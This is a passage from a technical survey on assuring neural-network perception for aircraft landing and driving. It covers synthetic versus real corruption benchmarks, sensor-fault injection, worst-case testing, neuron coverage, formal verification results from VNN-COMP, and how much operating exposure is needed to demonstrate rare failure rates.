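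Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All the networks had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city scenes in mostly good conditions. The researchers tested each network on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. The table shows the correlation across networks between scores on the corrupted images and scores on ACDC, where 1 is perfect. The last column is the square of the correlation, the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.

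| Artificial corruption | Recorded condition | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruption is a reliable substitute on average but not for every condition. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. This may be because ImageNet-C's fog spreads a cloudy pattern over the picture regardless of distance, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it is unsurprising that it failed to predict performance at night.

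A high correlation does not establish how well a network will perform in real conditions. If every network scored 30 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation could still be perfect, but a network that met its requirement in the artificial test could fail on the road. The study also compares only one point on each severity curve. It used the middle severity because the lowest was too weak and the highest too strong for these networks.

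*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses much the same analysis to argue for artificial corruptions instead of recordings of bad weather. That may be defensible for snow if the aim is to choose between networks, but the weak correlation for fog is a reason to record real fog.

Runway researchers have fewer results they can compare. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data sets for vision-based landing, notes that earlier studies typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their ODD in detail. If a study doesn't report the range of visibility in its test data, an engineer can't tell where its score belongs on a severity curve.

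### What clean and artificial scores predict

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) were more pessimistic about artificial tests in an earlier and larger study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings. Some settings used artificially altered images. Others used natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs that differ from the usual test images, such as those in Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set or frames from videos.

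Accuracy on the ordinary, clean test set predicted accuracy on the natural shifts well. Across the standard models, it accounted for 83% to 100% of the variation on four such data sets. To find out whether a technique adds anything beyond better clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve *β* through the standard models and measured how far above it a model *f* lies:

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*))

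Here acc₁ is the clean accuracy, acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted images, and *ρ* the effective robustness. A model that falls from 90% to 76% is still more accurate on the shifted images than one that falls from 80% to 75%. But if the curve predicts 80% for a model with 90% clean accuracy, the first model's effective robustness is −4 points. By this measure, robustness to artificial corruption was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

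Agnihotri and colleagues and Taori and colleagues disagree less than it seems. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, and a network that is better at recognising streets will do well on both the artificial and the recorded images. Taori and colleagues remove that effect before they compare. The natural shifts they study also come mainly from different ways of collecting photographs, not from fog or snow. Artificial tests can therefore help identify the generally better network, but they are weak evidence that a network copes with real adversity better than its clean score would suggest.

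Clean accuracy can distinguish models of widely different quality but not models that are nearly equal, such as the 50 retrained copies of ResNet-50. The final candidates for certification will probably be nearly equal too. Fitting the curve *β* for a new condition also requires testing many models on data from that condition, so testers still have to collect those data.

### Training on other conditions, and larger models

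Most evidence suggests that training on one condition does not help with others, so developers probably can't collect data in haze and skip snow. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models that used some robustness technique, such as training on altered images or worst-case inputs, and most of these techniques brought no benefit on the natural shifts.

There are exceptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against worst-case inputs, which attackers had got around, still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. The link between frost and fog suggests that similar-looking conditions may share a remedy, but that link comes from comparing test scores, without any training on frost. Developers can check by leaving one condition out of the training data, testing on it, and repeating this for each condition. Without such a check, it is safer to assume each condition needs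 its own training data.

More varied training data improved robustness more than any technique did. One ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes reached an effective robustness of 2.1 points on natural shifts, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5. Dataset size alone did not guarantee robustness, since another ResNet, trained on 300 million images, scored −0.23. Even the best models were still far from closing the gap.

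Larger pretrained models have lost less performance under artificial corruption. In the underspecification study, the larger BiT lost only about half as many points to motion blur as ResNet-50 did. These results date from 2020 and don't establish how today's much larger image models behave. Agnihotri and colleagues show that Mask2Former, a more recent network, still labels street scenes badly in both recorded and artificial snow and fog.

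### Injecting sensor failures

To test a failure case, engineers replace good sensor data with the data a failed sensor would produce. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) presents a toolkit of 94 routines for doing this: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels and can alter consecutive frames. The toolkit labels every frame with the type and severity of the failure, so testers can measure how long a monitor takes to detect it.

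Scoring the network image by image can miss such failures.

| Failure | How testers inject it | What an image-by-image score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | Repeat an earlier image | The vehicle has moved on |
| Dropped lidar | Delete some or all laser returns | An obstacle disappears from data that otherwise look normal |
| Blocked lens | Cover part of the image | A hidden corner may have no position the network could know |
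| Miscalibration | Rotate or shift one sensor against another | Each sensor's data look normal on their own |

If the camera image freezes during an approach at 33 m/s (about 65 knots), the network still places the runway corners correctly in the old image. After three seconds, the aircraft is about 100 metres closer to the runway and, on a normal 3-degree descent, about 5 metres lower than the display indicates. Testers catch this error only if they compare the output with the aircraft's true position at that moment.

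If a car's lidar is miscalibrated by one degree relative to the camera, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side in the lidar data. Both sensors have detected the person, but the software may fail to match the two detections.

*MSC-Bench* (2025) tests camera-lidar driving perception under 16 types of corruption. One of its severity scales is the number of cameras that have dropped out, which has an obvious operational meaning. Six of the 16 types pair crashed cameras or lost frames with a lidar problem, such as interference or missing echoes.

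A perception error matters less if the rest of the car can compensate for it. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore counts safety violations by a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo. The paper's tool, FADE, injects sensor failures and searches for situations in which they cause problems. The study compares these failures with corruptions from an existing benchmark.

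| Benchmark corruption | Average violations | Failure in FADE | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise in lidar data | 41.1 | Lidar line fault | 51.0 |
| Impulse noise in lidar data | 60.5 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Rain | 25.8 | Rain on lens and lidar | 38.7 |

FADE's failures produced between 24% and 50% more violations, and the ranges over repeated runs hardly overlapped. Generic noise may therefore understate the effects a failed sensor can have. These figures are based on violations found by a search, so they don't estimate how often a car with a faulty lidar would have an accident.

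An injected sensor failure may differ from a real one, just as artificial fog may differ from real fog. Possenti and colleagues imitate the symptoms of failure in the data and do not measure particular hardware breaking down. An aircraft maker could check some of the injection routines against real damage by cracking a few lenses and loosening a few mounts. EASA's objective IMP-11 already calls for tests of the component connected to its sensors, and these would be a natural place to include a damaged sensor.

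### Worst-case inputs

An ordinary test samples disturbances and averages the results, whereas a worst-case test looks for the disturbance that does most harm. Let *T*(*x*; *θ*) be the image *x* after a disturbance with settings *θ*, such as an angle of tilt and a sideways shift. If Θ contains all the settings that the ODD permits, the tester searches for

max over *θ* in Θ of error( *f*(*T*(*x*; *θ*)) )

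In general terms, a program tries a setting, measures the error, and moves towards settings that increase it.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) considers such disturbances for a complete landing system. A network proposes several candidate runways, each with a confidence. The system selects the candidate with the highest confidence and calculates a position geometrically from its corner points.

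The selection step can turn a small change in the network's outputs into a large change in the calculated position. If the network gives the runway a confidence of 0.81 and a parallel taxiway 0.79, a slight tilt might reverse the order, and the calculated position would jump to the taxiway. Testers who examine only the network could miss this, so the search has to cover the whole chain.

Video offers a natural version of the same test. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on selected video frames with accuracy on the worst frame among their neighbours, which look almost identical to a person. Models trained to resist worst-case inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. Their predictions were more consistent, but their overall accuracy was lower. On the first set, ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate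 on the worst frames than the same models without it.

EASA suggests adding the worst-case inputs that testers find to the training data and retraining the network, after which testers need to search again. If they find no failures, that does not prove that none exist. Proving that would require a mathematical analysis of the network. If they do find a failure, they know it is possible but not how often it will occur.

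### Why failures get fewer tests than weather

Possenti and colleagues report that public data sets for adverse driving deal mainly with weather. Hardware, calibration and software failures are scarce in them, as are combinations. There is particularly little research on radar failures.

Data from bad weather is easier to collect than data from failed sensors. A team can wait for fog and drive through it, and other teams with similar cameras can use the recordings. Few operators would fly with a cracked lens to gather data, and the images might apply only to that lens. Public data sets are therefore a poor guide to how a particular camera will fail, and its supplier may be the only company with records of real breakdowns.

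Responsibility is also divided. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough, for example in fog. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software failures to the first standard and environmental interference to the second. Combinations of these problems often fall under both standards. A team testing the network in fog may assume that the hardware team has dealt with lidar failures, so a lidar failure in fog may go untested.

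Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods, which combine data from several sensors, can also mask degraded data without identifying the faulty sensor. For example, a car with a failing camera may still score well because its lidar compensates, until the lidar also fails.

### What counts as a pass

The correct answer for an image taken in fog is usually the same as in clear weather. After a sensor failure, the correct answer may change, so the tester has to define it. The definition should cover which failure occurs, how severe it is, how long it lasts, and when it begins during the approach. It should also state how far the answer may deviate from the true situation and when the system may return no answer.

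A pass mark based only on overlap with the true runway area can accept a worse detection and reject a better one. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a landing system that crops the image to the runway before locating the corners. The crop must contain the whole runway but be small enough to avoid inaccuracies from rescaling. A crop that cuts 5% off one end of the runway overlaps the true area by 95% but loses corners. A crop that includes the whole runway and 20% extra has an overlap of only 83%, but the next stage can use it.

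To withhold bad answers, a system must be able to detect them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and Carneiro, 2025) adapts a method for detecting faulty signals in satellite navigation. A network estimates its uncertainty about each point on the runway, and the system rejects outputs that are inconsistent with one another.

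The principle is easy to see with four corners. They supply eight coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left over for checking. The software calculates the position, works out where the corners should then appear, and compares:

*R* = Σ ( (measured − expected) / *σ* )²

where *σ* is the predicted uncertainty of each coordinate. A large *R* means that at least one corner is probably wrong. A frozen image would pass this check, because its corners fit together perfectly. Detecting it takes something else, such as a comparison of successive frames.

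Suppose testers run 1,000 images through a cracked lens and get these results:

| | Answer shown | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 665 | 35 |
| Network wrong | 15 | 285 |

The network alone was wrong on 30% of the images. Of the 680 answers shown to the pilot, 15 (2.2%) were wrong. To pass, the system must meet two limits, one on wrong answers shown and one on answers withheld. The second limit is needed because a system that never answers would always meet the first.

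The limit on refusals depends on whether the ODD includes cracked lenses. If it doesn't, refusing every image taken through one is correct, and the limit applies only to images from an undamaged camera. If it does, 320 refusals in 1,000 images may be too many, even though 285 of them prevented an error.

The test should also account for the state of other equipment. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* describes vision-based landing as a backup for when satellite navigation or the airport's instrument landing system is degraded or unavailable. A pilot who loses camera guidance while those systems work can use them instead. When they don't work, a refusal by the vision system to give an estimate may leave the pilot with no guidance. The test therefore needs a separate limit on refusals for that case, and a deadline for alerting the pilot that the vision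 system has stopped producing estimates.

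## Analysis of the trained network: neuron coverage and formal proof

The experiments described so far do not require looking inside the network. Verifiers who have the weights can also record which parts of the network a test set activates, and try to prove that every input in some region gives an acceptable output, which a search for worst-case inputs cannot establish.

### Neuron coverage

In many networks, the simple function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, *z*, is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

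ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed measuring a test set by the neurons it activates:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage in ordinary software. The effect of a neuron that no test activates is untested, just like code that no test executes. Unlike a network's code coverage, its neuron coverage at least varies between test sets. In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST test set activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

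A very small network shows where the analogy fails. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose the output *y* must never exceed 1.5. The test input (1, 0) makes both neurons output 1, so *y* is 0. The network passes this test, which alone achieves 100% neuron coverage. But the input (1, 1), which activates only one of the neurons, gives *y* = 2 and breaks the requirement. A neuron contributes to many different outputs, so activating it once provides little evidence about the other outputs.

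The same happens in larger networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved almost 100% neuron coverage, and reports finding corner-case behaviour even after coverage was complete. The coverage probably differs from the MNIST figures because the networks and thresholds differ, which is a reason to distrust any coverage figure reported without its network and threshold.

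Researchers responded with finer measures. *k*-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond that range. Other measures are based on the most active neurons in each layer, or on how a change in one neuron affects a neuron in the next. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six such measures and applies it to networks including TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft follow a taxiway.

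### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Larger test sets tend to activate more neurons and also find more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found can rise together even if higher coverage does not itself help find faults. A fair experiment has to control for the number of tests.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took programs that search for misleading inputs and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. The resulting test sets had higher coverage, but they found fewer faults, contained images that were less natural, and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes.

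Other studies mostly agree. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison using a larger model and confirmed that coverage-guided searches find faults less effectively than gradient-based searches, which follow the directions in which small input changes most affect the output. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more favourable, finding that neuron-based measures and measures based on other properties of the tests can complement each other.

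Neuron coverage is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for deciding when to stop testing, because even 100% coverage is poor evidence that the runway detector works. If no test image activates a group of the detector's neurons, engineers can look for images that do, and may discover a condition the tests missed.

### Proving a property with intervals

Formal verification replaces the list of test inputs with a region *X* and the list of correct answers with a set of allowed outputs *Y*. The verifier tries to prove that

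for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

or else to find a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is not allowed.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose the output of the small network must never fall below −0.5. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1. After ReLU, *h*₁ lies in [0, 2] and *h*₂ in [0, 1]. The lower bound on *y* is the smallest *h*₁ minus the largest *h*₂, which is 0 − 1 = −1.

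This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It combines *h*₁ = 0, which occurs only when both inputs are 0, with *h*₂ = 1, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 1. No input satisfies both conditions, and the true minimum is 0, but the interval calculation does not account for how the two neurons depend on each other.

### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is inconclusive, verification programs split the problem and try again. Cutting the range of *x*₁ in half gives two smaller regions:

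| Region | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| *x*₁ from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |

The output can't fall below −0.5 in either half, so the requirement holds for the whole region. This method, called branch-and-bound, calculates a bound for each piece, discards the pieces where the bound proves the property, searches the others for a counterexample, and splits any that remain.

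Cutting *x*₁ into *k* strips gives a lower bound of −1/*k*, so proving *y* ≥ −0.01 takes 100 strips, and no number of strips can prove *y* ≥ 0. Here, splitting on whether the second neuron is active proves *y* ≥ 0 with only two cases. If the neuron is inactive, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *h*₁, which can't be negative. If it is active, *y* is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which can't be negative either.

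Each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most proofs need to check far fewer, because many neurons are always active or always inactive within a small input region. Modern programs also calculate tighter bounds by describing each neuron's limits as linear functions of the inputs, which keeps some of the dependence between neurons that plain intervals lose.

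### ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. An experimental version uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

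Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score in that region. Their program, also called Reluplex, adapts a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. It could prove such properties for every real-valued input in the region, which no finite set of tests can do. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some attempts never finished.

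Researchers now use the same problems in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Checking four requirements on all 45 networks and six on a single network gives 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT solved each of the first 45 problems on the list in less than three seconds.

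The results also show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without branching, solved 92 of the 186.

The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs because each is a specific encounter that engineers can examine to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong. Proofs also overcome a limit of the bin-coverage audit of VerticalCAS, which counted a bin as covered if it held a single point, even if the correct advice changed inside the bin.

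### From five numbers to an image

The regions for ACAS Xu have a plain meaning because each input is a physical quantity. For the runway detector, the goal would be to prove that the network finds the runway in every foggy image, but nobody can specify that set of images mathematically. The haze formula used for the severity curve requires the distance to every object and assumes that the haze is equally thick everywhere. Real fog comes in banks, blurs edges and spreads the glow of lights, and there is no agreed formula for all of these effects.

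Most proofs about images therefore start from one picture and allow each pixel value to change by a small amount *ε*:

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

A typical *ε* is between 1 and 8 brightness levels out of 255, but haze changes pixels much more than that. For a dark object 2 km away with a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, seen through haze with a brightness of 0.8, the formula gives a pixel brightness of 0.47 when visibility is 10 km and 0.62 when it is 5 km, a difference of about 38 levels. A region wide enough to include this change, with every pixel free to vary independently, would also include pictures in which the runway is unrecognisable, so no network could satisfy the requirement throughout that region.

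The table shows what α,β-CROWN, the winning program in 2026, achieved on a selection of problems.

| Network | Numbers that vary | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 2 to 16 in the robustness problems | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 5,376 pixel values | 93 | 6 | 1 |
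| Small object detector | 8,112 pixel values | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 pixel values | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who propose the problems choose them to be neither too easy nor impossible, so these figures are not success rates for typical networks. The object detector is also a simplified version of YOLOv2 that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, while the runway detector's pictures contain almost a hundred times as many pixel values.

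Network size alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of those properties allowed changes to only one pixel, while others allowed slight changes to all 150,528 input values.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but those networks tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. One classifier trained for changes of up to 2 brightness levels is right on 83.5% of the original test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stays right under such changes on 66.0%. For a version trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts remained undecided after 1,000 seconds.

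### Proofs about physical changes

Verifiers can get a more meaningful region by describing how a physical change alters the picture. If all the pixels become brighter or darker together, then

*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *b*, with *b* between −0.1 and 0.1

If we ignore pixels that reach pure black or white, a formula with one variable, *b*, can describe the change in brightness. The verifier puts this formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network has one input, *b*, instead of 786,432, and a proof covers every brightness in the range. The haze formula could be added in the same way, with visibility as the input, if the distances in the picture are known. A proof would then cover every visibility between the few at which the severity curve measures performance, but only for one picture and one model of haze.

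Camera movement is harder, because objects shift from one pixel to another. The MetaRoom problems use a dense three-dimensional map of indoor scenes to calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres either way or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre this way would take 50,000 proofs for each scene and direction.

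Another approach uses a second network to generate the input images. The taxiing controller in the table steers an aircraft using camera images. Its verifiers vary four numbers instead of the pixels: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The second network turns these numbers into an image, and the controller responds to it. With only four inputs, a proof can cover a wide range of positions.

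The proof applies only to images that the generator can draw. If its training images contained no wet taxiways, it probably can't draw one, whatever values the two numbers for the surroundings take. The verifier would then need independent evidence that the generated images include everything relevant in the ODD, which is the same completeness problem as in the data audit.

### Closed-loop proofs

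The ACAS Xu properties concern a single decision. They don't establish that two aircraft will miss each other, because each advisory changes the drone's path and therefore the next input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, distinguish open-loop verification, which considers the outputs for a set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which considers a network that controls a moving system. If *s* is the state of the system and *g* describes how it moves, then

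*s*(next) = *g*( *s*, *f*(*s*) )

The verifier starts from a region of possible states, calculates a region that contains all the possible outputs, then one that contains all the possible next states, and repeats. If none of these regions includes a collision, the encounter is safe for the period covered. But each region has to be slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If every step enlarges the region by an unnecessary 5%, after 60 steps it is almost 19 times as wide as it should be, and may include collisions that can't happen.

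Verifiers can avoid the long chain of steps by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. They have to prove that the set contains no collisions and that every state in it leads to a next state that is also in it. Proving this for one step then proves safety for all future steps. In the 2026 competition, the twelve cersyve problems involved proving or disproving these conditions over entire bounded state spaces with two to six dimensions. The best programs proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

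A related method proves that some quantity keeps decreasing, as a ball in a bowl loses energy until it settles at the bottom. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 such properties for a controller of a small simulated drone and refuted the other 12. However, the equations of motion in these problems come from another neural network that approximates the drone. The proofs hold for the approximation, so a claim about the real drone would also need a limit on how much the two differ.

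### ForMuLA and the life of a bearing

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial component in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) and published their report in April 2023. The component estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights along a series of sensor measurements.

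Collins has published three such networks for the competition, with between 400 and 800 inputs each, and three kinds of requirement:

- Robustness: if a few measurements change by between 5% and 40%, the estimate must change by no more than a set amount.
- Monotonicity: if certain measurements shift in one direction, the estimate must also move in a consistent direction, for example downwards as signs of wear increase.
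- If-then rules: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in an expected range.

The robustness requirement closely matches EASA's definition of stability in objective LM-12. A proof covers every permitted disturbance, including those a test would not try. But LM-12 covers the whole ODD, while the robustness and monotonicity proofs each start from one randomly chosen test point, and the robustness problems disturb at most 16 inputs. Only the if-then rules are stated over ranges that don't depend on a particular measurement.

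EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* showed that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, could help assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks. The tools have since improved. In 2026, seven programs solved all 62 of the Collins problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. This is good evidence that the tools can handle networks with up to 262,000 weights and a few hundred measurements, but such networks are much easier to verify than a camera system.

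In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière of Collins proposes proving a bound on the generalisation error that, unlike a statistical bound, has no confidence level attached. Any such bound must rest on some knowledge of the correct outputs for inputs between the labelled examples, because analysing the network shows only what it will output.

### What a proof leaves open

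A network can satisfy every requirement and still give bad advice in situations that none of them covers. The ACAS Xu requirement about a head-on intruder covers about one part in 40 million of the declared input space by volume. That small region clearly matters, but the ten requirements together do not define correct advice. The gap between what is proved and what is correct is wider for images, since most proofs establish only that the answer is stable, even if it is wrong.

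Numerical precision is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two computers that add the same products in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to exceed the input limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges would accept both results. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs and put outputs that meet the conditions only to within 0.0001 in a separate class. For an aircraft, the verifier should analyse the version of the network converted for the on-board computer, or prove the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

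The verification programs also contain faults. Eight of the thirteen entries in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the main part of the competition. α,β-CROWN had one, while PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. A team at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months, using the AI programming tool Claude Code. Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, because anyone can run a counterexample through the network. On a set of 200 problems about image classifiers, a program called ACT claimed to have proved all 200, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT may be right, but the organisers had no independent way to check. Ladner and colleagues want future entries to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

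A proof starts from the inputs the network receives. If an altimeter may be wrong by up to 50 feet, the verifier can widen the input region by 50 feet and prove the property for every reading that could occur. That doesn't work for a stuck altimeter or a frozen camera, because the error has no fixed limit. Proofs about the network can't establish how often such failures happen or whether the rest of the system detects them.

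## Operating records: how much exposure rare failures demand and what fleets have shown

An operating record, unlike a proof about the network, covers the cameras, the computer and the network together, in conditions the testers may not have thought of. If a system has guided a thousand aircraft to a landing in fog without a failure, that is evidence that it is reliable, even to someone who can't explain how the network works. The strength of the evidence depends on how rare failures are supposed to be.

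### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, where a trial may be a landing, an hour or a mile, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a record so long that a system with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

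(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is −3.00, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

The 299 images for an accuracy of 99% and the 3,000 approaches for a failure rate of one in a thousand come from this rule. It requires far fewer trials than Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.8 million approaches for a margin of 0.001, but it applies only if no trial fails. After one failure the testers need about 4.7/*p* trials in total to make the same claim, and after two about 6.3/*p*.

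Like the test on 299 images, the rule can reject good systems. Even a system ten times better than required fails it about a quarter of the time.

### Flight hours, road miles and landings in fog

Aviation's strictest requirement is a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate them.

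The best-known calculation for cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this, as quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018). When the study was published, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

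Injuries are far more common than deaths, so studying them takes much less driving. Fortune reports 2.29 million injuries in a year over about 3 trillion miles, or 76 per 100 million miles.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate | Miles needed to measure the same rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
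| Injury | 76 | 3.9 million | 126 million |

The last column assumes that the cars are about as safe as human drivers. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, so a fleet has to drive until that many have happened.

An automatic landing system whose ODD includes fog might be required to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 foggy landings. Demonstrating this would take 3,000 landings in fog without a failure. If fog occurs on 1% of landings and nobody selects for it, the operator needs 300,000 landings to collect 3,000 in fog. One test aircraft landing ten times a day would take 82 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft landing four times a day each would take 75 days, but those aircraft would already be in service. The system could run in the background while their pilots land. This would yield estimates to check, but wouldn't show what happens when the system's output steers the aircraft.

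Equipment failures require even more exposure. If one landing in 10,000 takes place with an undetected camera fault, regardless of the weather, fog and a faulty camera coincide on one landing in a million. Collecting 3,000 such landings would take three billion landings in all, or about 2,000 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Testers therefore have to create this combination deliberately, because the fleet will not encounter it often enough in operation.

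### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

The strictest reliability requirements were too demanding to verify by testing long before anyone proposed a neural network for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli made this case at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered two ways to avoid the amount of testing required and rejected both.

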